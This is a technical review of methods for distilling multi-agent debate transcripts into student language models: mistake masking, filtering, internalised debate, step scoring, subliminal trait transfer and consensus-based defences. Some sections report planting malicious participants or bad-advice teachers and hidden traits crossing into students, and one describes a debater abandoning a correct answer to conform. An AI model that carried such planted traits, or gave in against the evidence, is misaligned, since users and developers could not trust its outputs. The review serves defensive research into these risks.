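Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) ran the most careful test of masking in *Physics of Language Models*. They trained small models from scratch on computer-generated word problems, so they could choose exactly where to insert mistakes and corrections. Each step of a solution defines one quantity, and the typical mistake is to start on a quantity before calculating the numbers it depends on. At the start of each step, the researchers inserted such a mistake with a fixed probability, followed by a marker meaning "go back" and then the right step.

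The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over easy and hard problems. All the models trained on the same number of tokens, so those with more mistakes in their data saw fewer problems.

| Chance of an inserted mistake at each step | No mask | Mistakes masked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.8 | – |
| 5% | 93.3 | 93.1 |
| 10% | 94.9 | 94.8 |
| 20% | 96.2 | 96.3 |
| 50% | 97.5 | 97.7 |

The corrections clearly helped, and the mask made almost no difference to accuracy. The models didn't pick up the habit of making mistakes. When they were trained without the mask on solutions with a 20% chance of a mistake at each step, they went back fewer than 0.3 times per problem on average. At 50%, they went back two to four times, and the mask reduced that number.

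Ye and colleagues explain why unmasked mistakes did so little harm. Suppose that at some point in a solution, two possible next steps are right and eight are wrong. Even if half the training texts contain a mistake there, each right step appears in 25% of them and each wrong one in about 6%, so the most probable next step is still a right one. The pen question is different because many transcripts may share the same mistake. If half the transcripts about pack prices open with "12 times 2", that mistake is at least as common as any correct opening, and a student trained without masking could well learn to start with it.

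The inserted mistakes were also much tidier than those in a debate, because each was corrected immediately and correctly. In Record 1, by contrast, B repeats its mistake a round later, and in Record 2 the last change of answer is the mistake. So these results don't show that a developer can safely train on raw transcripts.

Ye and colleagues also found, less encouragingly for distillation, that models trained only on error-free solutions were hard to teach to correct mistakes afterwards. Fine-tuning them with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters, did not improve accuracy significantly with or without the mask, and the smallest updates made the models worse. Training all the parameters worked, but it took about as many tokens as the original training.

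Detecting mistakes was much easier to teach than correcting them. A simple classifier reading a model's internal activations predicted with 99% accuracy whether a quantity was ready to calculate. When the researchers used it to make the model retry bad steps, accuracy on one set of hard problems rose only from 78% to 80%, whereas training from scratch on corrections raised it to 95%. A student could therefore learn from transcripts to object to an answer long before it learned to fix one. Models that already correct themselves sometimes, as many newer ones do, may need less training than these did.

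The corrections don't have to come from a debate. Ye and colleagues also made artificial ones by taking a correct solution, inserting a later step too early as the "mistake", and following it with the step that belonged there. This worked nearly as well as the carefully designed mistakes. But it teaches the student not to skip steps, and wouldn't teach it to notice that 2 dollars is the price of three pens.

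### Keeping only exchanges that end in a correction

A developer can filter transcripts instead of masking them, or do both. In *Training LLM-Based Agents with Synthetic Self-Reflected Trajectories and Partial Masking* (2025), a stronger model monitors a weaker one during a task, marks each wrong action and adds a reflection on it. Only successful attempts enter the training data. If success were judged by an answer key, such a filter would keep B's correction in Record 1 and discard Record 2's exchange, where A gives in and changes its answer from 8 to 24. It would keep both if success were judged by a vote, because 24 is the agreed answer in Record 2.

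If a filter keeps only corrections, the first answer in every text the student reads is wrong and somebody changes it, so the student may learn to change its own first answer even when it is right. This would raise *g* in the accuracy formula, although the data contain no surrenders. A student that gets 80% of its first answers right, corrects half its mistakes and abandons 15% of its right answers scores 78%, compared with 80% if it never revised.

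*Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models* deals with this by including texts whose first answer was right. In those texts, the critique confirms the answer and an end-of-text marker follows immediately. When the critique finds an error, a revision follows instead. The student therefore learns when to stop as well as how to revise. Record 1 contains a suitable example, in which A reads B's answer of 24, explains what is wrong with it and keeps its own answer.

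The developer can also turn a correction into an ordinary explanation, as the revisit stage of FAR does. In that stage, a copy of the student writes an explanation based on a teacher's solution. If the teacher had changed its answer to reach that solution, Zhou and colleagues showed the copy this change too. Where the question allowed it, the explanation had to cover why the wrong answer fails and then give a complete correct solution. In the pens example, the explanation might show that 24 dollars would buy 36 pens and then count the packs. The student learns to write this explanation from the question alone, so it never practises making the mistake first. Zhou and colleagues didn't test how much the contrast with the wrong answer contributed to FAR's gains.

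An experiment on the dangers of transcripts would have to separate faulty reasoning from faulty answers, because a transcript can contain either without the other. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) separates them by corrupting between 10% and 100% of the training texts in three ways: a wrong argument with a wrong answer, a wrong argument with the right answer, and a right argument with a wrong answer. The pen examples include all three. In Record 2, B's opening message has a wrong argument and a wrong answer. D's discount argument is wrong but has the right answer, while A argues correctly from packs, then surrenders and ends with the wrong answer, 24. The paper uses six types of error, placed in either the first or the last equation, which gives 361 fine-tuned models including one uncorrupted baseline. A version for debates would need one more condition, in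 which the corrupted texts all contain the same mistake.

### *Latent Agents*: a debate inside one model

In *Latent Agents*, Yi, Mueller and Lee (2026) first train the student to write debates and then train it to stop. In the first stage, fine-tuning teaches a single model the structure of a debate, so that it can produce the contributions of several participants by itself. The second stage uses reinforcement learning to train the model to carry out the debate internally, with rewards that change during training and a limit on the length of its output.

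A length limit forces the student to leave out part of the debate, and the reward determines which answer the remaining text leads to. If a student has learned to answer the pen question with all nine messages of Record 1, and the limit then falls from 270 tokens to 40, it can no longer write B's mistake, A's criticism and B's correction, but it has room to count the packs and give the answer. If the reward favours right answers, the student keeps the correct argument and drops the mistakes and corrections. If the reward instead favoured agreement with a majority that had answered 24, the student would keep "12 times 2".

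Across several models and benchmarks, the trained models matched or exceeded the accuracy of explicit debate while using up to 93% fewer tokens. MAGDI's student also saved most of the tokens but was far less accurate than the discussion it replaced, so the matched accuracy is more impressive than the token savings. However, explicit debate is not always a demanding standard, since Choi and colleagues found that a vote on the opening answers often did as well or better. A student that matches a debate may also reproduce its wrong answers.

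Yi and colleagues then looked for the participants inside the trained model. While a language model processes text, each layer represents every token as a long list of numbers, its activations. Researchers can often find a direction in this space that corresponds to a trait, and can strengthen or weaken the trait by adding or subtracting that direction as the model runs. In its simplest form, this steering replaces an activation *h* with

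$$h' = h - \alpha v$$

where *v* is the direction and *α* sets how strongly to suppress it. Training on internal debate had produced directions that corresponded to the perspectives of different participants, although a single set of parameters was now producing all the text.

To test whether this could help with safety, Yi and colleagues used internalised debate to train malicious participants into a model, then subtracted their directions. The harmful behaviour was easier to locate and suppress than in base models, and suppressing it reduced general performance less.

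This result is promising for a developer who discovers after training that one of several teachers was compromised. Subtracting one direction would take far less work than retraining without that teacher, which would require new debates because the other teachers had read and answered its messages. The method may not work for students trained on unsigned solutions, as MAGDI's were, because their training text doesn't show which teacher wrote what.

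The method is much better suited to suppressing a malicious participant than to correcting an honest mistake. The researchers planted the bad behaviour, so they knew whose direction to look for. In Record 2, B and C make the mistake independently and A then adopts it, so suppressing B's direction would still leave A and C arguing for 24. A mistake that all the teachers share isn't specific to any participant, and it may have no direction that a developer could subtract without also damaging the student's ability to price pens.

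### *AgentArk*: three ways to use the same debates

*AgentArk* extracts reasoning from the transcripts instead of training on them whole. Five copies of a teacher debate for up to three rounds, and a sixth summarises the final answer. A separate model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, then compares each final answer with the known one. This step doesn't check the reasoning, so D's discount argument would pass. The method prioritises corrective traces, in which a teacher starts with a wrong step and reaches the right answer after criticism.

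The simplest of the three methods fine-tunes the student on a successful chain of reasoning followed by its answer. The loss covers every token of the chain, so a trace that corrects a wrong step also trains the student to write that step. The second method selects correct chains that differ in structure, so it would take both A's chain, which uses packs, and C's, which uses the unit price, from Record 1. It skips any question that fewer than two teachers got right.

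The third method scores individual steps. A process reward model, which estimates how good each step of a solution is, learns from the debates by comparing steps. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{step}}(\phi) = -\sum_t \log \frac{\exp\big(\sigma(R_\phi(r_t^+))/\tau\big)}{\sum_{r \in \{r_t^+\} \cup N_t} \exp\big(\sigma(R_\phi(r))/\tau\big)}$$

where *R_φ(r)* is the score of step *r*, *r_t⁺* is a good step, *N_t* is a set of steps from other teachers' reasoning that serve as bad examples, and *τ* controls how sharply the loss separates them. If "four packs" and "12 times 2" get the same score, the pair adds 0.69 to the loss. If *σ* gives them 0.7 and 0.4 and *τ* is 0.1, it adds 0.05. The student then writes several attempts at each question, and reinforcement learning makes those with above-average step scores more probable.

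The design rewards steps that agree with the debate's consensus, so it measures agreement more directly than truth. In Record 1, C's correct calculation by unit price could be used as the bad example alongside A's calculation by packs. The answer key limits the damage, because a debate enters the data only if its consensus is right. Samanta and colleagues' method has no such check, so a step scorer trained on their debates would learn to prefer "12 times 2" wherever that mistake had become the consensus.

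The reported dataset sizes may be counts from before the filtering. For every teacher model and every source of questions, the dataset has six chains of reasoning per question, for example 44,838 for the 7,473 questions from GSM8K. Five debaters and a summariser would produce exactly six if the filter rejected nothing, but it is very unlikely that every teacher solved every problem.

### What the students gained

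*AgentArk* reports that the trained students improve by an average of 4.8% over the untrained ones, but remain slightly less accurate than the debates. This figure matches the published scores if it covers only step scoring with Qwen3-32B as the teacher and measures each gain relative to the student's starting score. The average gain is then 2.5 percentage points. The table shows the changes in percentage points with this teacher, averaged over four sets of training questions. MedMCQA is a set of multiple-choice questions from medical exams.

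| Student | Test | Before | One chain | Several chains | Step scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | GSM8K | 88.2 | −1.8 | −0.6 | +0.8 |
| Llama3-8B | GSM8K | 75.3 | +0.4 | +1.1 | +1.1 |
| Gemma-7B | GSM8K | 51.1 | +9.6 | +14.3 | +12.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | GSM8K | 69.1 | −0.7 | +1.7 | +1.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | GSM8K | 41.9 | −0.8 | +4.2 | +0.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | MedMCQA | 59.7 | −0.2 | −0.6 | +1.8 |
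| Llama3-8B | MedMCQA | 56.9 | +2.7 | +0.6 | +3.9 |
| Gemma-7B | MedMCQA | 49.3 | 0.0 | −0.7 | +0.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | MedMCQA | 42.3 | +1.0 | +0.6 | +1.1 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | MedMCQA | 32.2 | +0.9 | +1.7 | +1.4 |

Almost half of the total gain from step scoring comes from one student, Gemma-7B, on GSM8K. But across three teachers, five students, two tests and four sets of training questions, none of the method's 120 scores fell below the untrained student's. Fine-tuning on one chain lowered the score in 57 of the 120 cases, and training on several chains did so in 58. There are no error bars, so many of the small changes may be noise. Step scoring also used far more computing power, with eight GPUs running for about 20 hours compared with one GPU for six to eight hours.

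The gains averaged 4–6% and reached 30% on test questions like those in the training data. On other kinds of questions, they averaged 1–3% and reached 7%. With step scoring, the choice of training questions mattered little. Gemma-7B scored 63.1% on GSM8K after training on GSM8K and 63.4% after training on medical questions. It can't have learned much arithmetic from debates about medicine, so it probably learned something more general, such as how to set out an answer. The choice of questions mattered much more with training on several chains, where Gemma-7B's scores ranged from 58.2% to 73.8%. If step scoring passes on little of what the teachers wrote about any particular question, it should also pass on fewer of their mistakes, but *AgentArk* doesn't test this.

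Students trained on GSM8K debates also improved on some open-ended tasks. On QMSum, which asks for summaries of meetings, Qwen3-8B's F1 score, which measures overlap with the reference answers, rose from 14.9 to 17.8. The smallest student, Qwen3-0.6B, improved less on such tasks. Increasing the number of teachers in the debate from five to 10 or 20 produced modest gains for Qwen3-8B but no further benefit for smaller students.

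### How much of this needed a debate

Several comparisons in *AgentArk* suggest that debate contributed little. In one, Qwen3-8B learned from AgentVerse, a system in which several agents collaborate, instead of from debates. Its GSM8K score moved from 88.17% to 88.12% with one chain, 88.48% with several chains and 88.53% with step scores. On MedMCQA, the largest change was 0.20 points. These changes amount to almost no effect, though *AgentArk* presents them as evidence that the method works with any kind of multi-agent system.

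Training on the debates themselves didn't help the same student much more. After training on GSM8K debates, it scored 86.7% with one chain, 87.1% with several and 89.1% with step scores. A strong student seems to have little to gain from this kind of data, whichever system produces it. Step scoring also did only slightly better than on-policy self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own attempts. Step scoring improved the GSM8K score by 1.62%, compared with 0.99% for self-distillation.

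Mixing the teachers didn't help either. Gemma-7B gained between 1.9 and 2.7 points, depending on the method, when five different models debated, compared with average GSM8K gains of 9.6 to 14.3 when the teachers were all copies of Qwen3-32B. A student may learn more easily from one strong teacher with a consistent style, even though earlier evidence suggested that variety makes a debate more accurate.

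A pilot study motivated the training on reasoning by finding that training on answers alone could make students worse. The pilot used correct answers from the datasets rather than answers the teachers had agreed on, so it tests the effect of leaving out reasoning but not the quality of a consensus. The table compares the pilot's results with those of step scoring, in per cent, for students trained and tested on the same kind of question.

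| Student | GSM8K: before | Answers only | Step scores | MedMCQA: before | Answers only | Step scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 75.3 | 63.6 | 76.9 | 56.9 | 60.4 | 60.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 88.2 | 81.4 | 89.1 | 59.7 | 63.0 | 63.1 |
| Gemma-7B | 51.1 | 56.6 | 63.1 | 49.3 | 57.1 | 50.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 69.1 | 59.6 | 70.4 | 42.3 | 49.5 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 41.9 | 37.9 | 42.8 | 32.2 | 38.9 | 34.4 |

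On GSM8K, training on bare answers lowered the scores of four of the five students, probably because it taught them to skip the working. On MedMCQA, it raised scores by an average of 5.7 points, compared with 2.6 points from step scoring. Medical exam questions depend more on knowing facts than on working through steps, and a known answer supplies the fact directly. When questions are mostly about facts, a developer with an answer key may therefore get more from the key than from a debate.

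### Does the reasoning improve?

*AgentArk* also claims that step scoring improves how students reason. The researchers had another model, InternLM-2.5-20b-chat, rate samples of the students' solutions on how well they divide the problem into steps, check intermediate results, find errors and stay coherent. They also measured perplexity on correct solutions, which is lower when a model assigns the text a higher probability.

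| Measure | Untrained | One chain | Several chains | Step scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Division into steps | 2.75 | 3.13 | 3.38 | 3.23 |
| Checking of intermediate results | 2.41 | 3.48 | 4.04 | 4.07 |
| Finding errors | 1.97 | 2.19 | 2.91 | 2.78 |
| Coherence | 1.88 | 2.25 | 3.07 | 3.96 |
| Perplexity (lower is better) | 1.92 | 1.64 | 1.56 | 1.80 |

According to the paper's text, step scoring has the highest ratings on every measure of quality. But in the table, training on several chains did better on dividing problems into steps and on finding errors, and it also had the lowest perplexity. Step scoring is clearly ahead only on coherence, and the two are practically equal on checking.

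The published numbers also fit poorly with the headline claim that the size of the step scorer matters more than the size of the student. Replacing a scorer of 0.6 billion parameters with one of 8 billion left the Qwen3-0.6B student's average on GSM8K unchanged at 42.63% and raised the Qwen3-8B student's from 88.52% to 88.59%. On MedMCQA, the larger scorer lowered the small student's average by 0.07 points and raised the large student's by 0.14.

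A student can get higher ratings for checking without catching more mistakes. In the printed example, a girl has 5 green eggs, twice as many blue ones, one fewer pink than blue, and a third as many yellow as pink. The untrained model correctly adds these up to 27, then writes that the answer should be 24 and repeats its calculation many times. The trained student improves on this by working out 27 once. It then repeats the solution in prose and adds that its reasoning is correct. That last sentence looks like a check, but the student could have written it just as easily after a wrong solution. All five teachers had answered 27 and confirmed one another's work, so the student could have learned from them to approve solutions by habit.

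The example also contains no correction for the student to learn from, and *AgentArk* never compares students trained on corrective traces with students trained on clean ones. The gains therefore don't show whether it is worth keeping a mistake and its correction in the training data. They also don't show what happens after a wrong consensus, because the answer key is supposed to remove those cases. *AgentArk* warns that students may inherit persuasive but wrong reasoning, and recommends checking both the step scorer and the trained student before relying on them.

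## Teacher traits that pass through text with no visible error

A teacher can pass on a trait, such as a liking for an animal, through text that contains no mistakes and never mentions the trait. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) discovered this and called it subliminal learning. It can affect any training data that contains a teacher's own words, including rationales and transcripts, even if developers use answer keys, reviewers or masks, because these act only on faults that somebody can find.

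### Learning to like cats from lists of numbers

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe and repeat the original design in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. A system prompt (standing instructions that come before the conversation) tells the teacher model that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time. The teacher then continues lists of random three-digit numbers, and software discards any reply that contains anything else. The student is the same model without the prompt. After fine-tuning on 10,000 of these replies, it can name cats as its favourite animal more often than before. Cloud and colleagues got this result reliably with GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, but for only four animals with the smaller Qwen2.5-7B.

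In a version with 100,000 lists, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, asked students what animal they loved. The students named a cat in 42% of answers, up from 8% before training. When the teacher was instructed to hate cats, its students still named a cat in 39% of answers, so they had learned the topic but mostly not the attitude. The attitude did matter for owls and the colour crimson. Students chose owls as favourites in 9% of answers when their teachers loved owls and 0% when their teachers hated them. For crimson, the figures were 65% and 3%.

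Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, explain how numbers can carry a preference. The teacher's prompt shifts its activations in roughly the same direction whatever it is writing about. That direction is

$$v_{\text{teacher}} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[h(\text{trait prompt}, x) - h(\text{neutral prompt}, x)\big]$$

where *h* is the activation and *x* ranges over requests unrelated to the trait. The shift makes the teacher favour cats when the subject is animals, and it also slightly changes which numbers the teacher picks. A student that learns to pick the same numbers acquires a similar shift, and the preference comes with it. When Blank and colleagues removed this direction from the teacher while it wrote the lists, almost none of the effect remained.

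Their account also predicts which traits will pass to students. They added the direction for each of 16 animals to an untrained model, and students generally learned to prefer the animals whose directions had the strongest effect. For four animals, including frogs and giraffes, adding the direction had no effect and students learned no preference.

Most of this evidence concerns simple preferences. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports that transfer failed for a more complex idea, "AI is superior to humans". A teacher's misreading of "2 dollars for 3" is therefore unlikely to reach a student through unrelated text, though a general disposition, such as being rude or giving in easily, seems more likely to transfer.

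### When the effect appears and when it fails

Traits normally pass this way only when the teacher and student start from the same base model. Blank and colleagues suggest that this is because different models represent the same concept in different directions. They found that adding a trait's direction to a model helped it predict text from a copy of itself with that trait, but helped much less with text from another model. Adding the direction to OLMo made number lists from Qwen harder for it to predict.

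This makes hidden transfer less likely in MAGDI, whose student was unrelated to its teachers. Hidden transfer is a greater concern when the debaters are copies of the student's starting model. A plain copy has no trait that the student lacks, but a persona can give it one. A developer who assigns personas to such copies to make a debate more varied nearly repeats the cat-prompt experiment.

Using unrelated models doesn't guarantee protection either. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports a modified form of trait transfer that works across different models and survives a range of defences applied to the data.

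The original effect also depends on how the student trains. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, whose rank determines the number of added parameters. In one test, a Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After it trained on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, it mentioned them in 20.8% at rank 8, 50.4% at rank 32 and 22.0% at rank 256. The effect disappeared when they trained all the parameters. It also largely disappeared when the system prompt changed between training and testing. With an empty system prompt, the rank-32 student mentioned wolves in only 12.9% of its answers. A developer who tests a student under one prompt and deploys it under another could therefore miss a trait.

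Some models hardly show the effect. *Subliminal Steering* found meaningful transfer from a prompted teacher in only one of four models, and *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) found very little change in two Llama-3 students. The second paper's method could still approximately recover the teacher's prompt from data that hadn't changed any student's behaviour, so the absence of a trait in a student is weak evidence that the data don't carry it.

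### What this means for filtering

Correct solutions written by a cat-loving teacher would pass both an answer-key check and peer review, because their arguments are sound. Unlike D's discount argument, they contain no wrong step for a reader to find. Blank and colleagues found that traits also pass through code and paraphrases, so the effect is not limited to numbers.

Other methods can detect traits that a reader would miss. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) proposes a method that identifies and blocks a trait that nobody has specified in advance. Its experiments used a single model, and the method relies on the teacher showing the trait consistently across tasks, so it might miss a trait that appears only after a trigger. Amjith and colleagues compare the student's parameters before and after training and translate the change into words, which identified the trait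 of nearly every student. Both methods look for traits that the teacher has and the student's starting model lacks.

### Does a longer record give a trait more room?

There is a simple argument that longer text should transfer more of a teacher's trait. Amjith and colleagues cite work by Schrodi and colleagues that traced the transfer to rare positions where teachers with different traits would write different tokens. If one token in a hundred is at such a position, the 270 tokens of Record 1 would contain 2.7 of them on average, and a 40-token rationale would contain 0.4. If only one of the three teachers had the trait, its third of the transcript would still contain 0.9. The label "8" would contain none, because a teacher that loves cats and one that loves dogs would both write 8 if they solved the problem.

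Amjith and colleagues found that more text strengthened the effect. They measured how far students' internal representations of unrelated images moved towards those of images of the trait. The average shift was 0.81% of the full distance with 10,000 number lists and 5.44% with 100,000. The experiment varied the number of texts, not their length, so it supports the argument only indirectly.

A biased model can pass on a trait through the labels it chooses. Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, had a neutral student write five number lists for each request. A judge told to love an animal then picked a preferred and a dispreferred list, based on the probability it gave each one. The student read nothing the judge wrote. The table shows how much more the student preferred the animal than a control student did, in points on the study's scale.

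| Training data | Cat | Lion | Panda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers written by a biased teacher | +6.52 | +1.40 | +4.64 |
| Student's own numbers, fine-tuning on the judge's choices | +0.90 | +1.98 | +1.04 |
| Student's own numbers, DPO on the judge's pairs | +5.47 | +9.51 | +0.29 |

With DPO, the judge's choices had more effect than a teacher's text for lions but less for cats and pandas. The stronger effect that Magistrali and colleagues also report for cats (13.34) is the gap between students trained on the pairs and students trained on the same pairs reversed. Picking a best and a worst from five lists can convey up to log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits, though the paper describes each choice as one bit. When the judge had to state its choice in words, as a model reviewing a debate normally would, the effect was weak and often in the wrong direction.

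Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, gave students only a judge's scores for their own attempts. They established transfer from judge to student in 17 of 48 settings at their main threshold. They illustrate the size of the effect with a change of about 7% in the relative probability of two animals' names. They detected no transfer from judges of a different model family.

Short signals can therefore carry a trait too, but the risk comes from a biased selector choosing among texts. If an agreed answer has been checked against an answer key, a trait has almost no way to reach the student except through which questions the teachers got right. None of these experiments compared agreed answers, rationales and transcripts from the same debate, so the argument about length is untested for debates.

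### Keeping only what every teacher supports

Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026), in *Defense via Consensus*, try to remove traits without having to recognise them. They assume that a developer has several datasets meant to teach the same skill, each with its own unwanted side effects. They train one teacher on each dataset, starting each from the same base model. To write a training answer, they give every teacher the question and the answer so far, use a rule to combine the teachers' probabilities for the next token, sample a token from the result, and repeat. They then fine-tune a student, a fresh copy of the base model, on the finished texts but not the probabilities.

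The minimum rule keeps the lowest probability that any teacher gives to a token *v*, then rescales so that the total is 1:

$$p_{\min}(v) = \frac{\min_i p_i(v)}{\sum_u \min_i p_i(u)}$$

Suppose one of two teachers has acquired a liking for pandas, and the next word can be only one of three animals.

| Next word | Teacher 1 | Teacher 2 | Minimum | After rescaling | Average, for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
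| panda | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.35 |
| dog | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.40 |
| horse | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.25 |

The rule keeps 0.1 for "panda", which becomes 0.2 when divided by the sum of the three minimums, 0.5. A plain average would have given 0.35. Narang and colleagues also prove that penalising a student for moving away from each teacher amounts to a kind of averaging, which lets part of one teacher's trait through.

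Their base-relative rule looks at how far each teacher has moved from the base model, $\Delta_i(v) = p_i(v) - p_0(v)$. The score before rescaling is

$$s(v) = \begin{cases} p_0(v) + \min_i \Delta_i(v) & \text{if every teacher raised } v \\ p_0(v) + \max_i \Delta_i(v) & \text{if every teacher lowered } v \\ p_0(v) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In the first two cases, the rule keeps the smallest change that all the teachers made. If the base model's probabilities in the example match Teacher 2's, the rule restores them exactly, so "panda" returns to 0.1.

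### How much it removed

In the test of subliminal learning, two teachers learned a useful behaviour, which was to end their answers with a joke. Training on number lists also gave one teacher a preference for pandas and the other a preference for eagles. The student trained on base-relative text added the joke to 86.2% of its answers. When asked about its favourite animal, it named pandas 5.15% of the time and eagles 19.6% of the time, compared with 4.6% and 19.8% for the base model.

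Visible habits were also easy to remove. When the two teachers had each learned to open their answers with a different word, the student trained with the minimum rule never used either opening and still kept the joke in 301 of 320 answers.

A harder test used four teachers that had all learned to classify requests by intent. Between one and three of them had also been trained on bad medical advice. On their own, these teachers gave harmful answers in 39 to 46 of 80 cases, compared with one for the base model. The table shows the number of harmful answers out of 80.

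| Method | One bad teacher | Two | Three | Intent accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on all the data together | 17 | 19 | 34 | 85.0–86.4% |
| Averaging the teachers' parameter changes | 5 | 19 | 29 | 87.2% |
| Minimum rule | 8 | 13 | 13 | 86.7–87.8% |
| Base-relative rule | 3 | 4 | 3 | 86.7–86.9% |
| Student trained on base-relative text | 4 | 3 | 2 | 86.4–87.5% |
| Support from any three teachers | 1 | 13 | 36 | 86.4–87.5% |

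The base model's intent accuracy was 65.8%, so the students kept the useful skill. One good teacher was enough to block most of the bad advice under the base-relative rule, which falls back on a base model that rarely gave bad advice. But the bad teachers had all trained on the same data, as had the good ones, so this test doesn't show how well the method works with independently collected datasets.

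The student doesn't always match the text it learns from. In another experiment, with five bad-advice teachers and one good one, the base-relative rule produced 5 harmful answers out of 320, and its student produced 12. The student kept the joke in 203 answers, compared with 251 for the rule. Narang and colleagues caution that the two evaluations weren't fully matched.

Requiring every teacher's support can also remove useful behaviour. When only three of four teachers had learned to add a joke, the minimum rule produced no jokes in 128 answers. Using each token's third-highest probability instead of its lowest produced 104, and the student trained on that text produced 115. But three bad teachers can satisfy this relaxed rule by themselves, as the last row of the medical table shows. The number of teachers required to support a token has to be higher than the number that share any one unwanted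 trait, which a developer may not know.

A second relaxation handles differences in wording. One teacher introduced its joke with "Joke:" and the other with "Humor:", and the minimum rule kept a joke in only 5 of 128 answers. Narang and colleagues had each teacher draft several short continuations and gave extra probability to those that resembled another teacher's. This raised the number of jokes to 111, and the students trained on the result each produced 110. Neither relaxed rule let the teachers' opening words through.

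### Agreeing on tokens and agreeing on an answer

Teachers that agree on the answer 8 after a discussion may still have written very different arguments. If the developer trains the student on A's argument, all the wording comes from A, including any choices that a hidden trait influenced, and the other teachers have agreed only on the 8. Narang and colleagues' rules instead compare the teachers' support for every token. Their teachers never read one another's answers, so none can change its answer to match another's, as A did.

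The minimum rule would keep little of either "four packs" or "12 times 2" from the opening answers in Record 2. The base-relative rule would fall back on the base model, which may make the same mistake. As with a unanimity filter, a developer should apply these rules before any discussion, while A can still block 24. Even then, A's packs and C's unit price could cancel each other out in Record 1, much as "Joke:" and "Humor:" did. The rules also require teachers with the same tokenizer and accessible probabilities, which probably excludes many debates between different companies' models.

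Narang and colleagues also tested a method by Kalai and colleagues that accepts a complete response only if every teacher gives it enough probability, and otherwise returns nothing. It returned nothing for all 64 requests in the test with opening words. In the subliminal test it usually returned a response, but it kept more of the animal preference than the base-relative rule did.

### Traits that every teacher shares

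If the base model gives "panda" a probability of 0.1 and both teachers give it 0.6, the minimum rule keeps 0.6 and the base-relative rule keeps the whole increase. Discussion doesn't help either, because both teachers share the preference and neither has a reason to object. Subtracting one participant's direction from the student fails for the same reason.

Narang and colleagues acknowledge that agreement measures support, not correctness, and that one person posing as several sources could fake agreement. Copies of one model are a milder case of the same problem. The five copies of Qwen3-32B that debated in *AgentArk* had the same training, so they count as a single source for any trait that came from that training.

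Comparing such models with one another can't reveal what they have in common, which may account for most of their influence. In Kim and Choi's experiments, 96% to 99.6% of the judges' effect was common to all of them. Much of that was probably harmless, such as a preference for well-formed answers, but comparing the judges would also have missed any unwanted trait they shared. To look for such a trait, a developer needs either a model with a different origin or a test whose correct answers don't come from the teachers.
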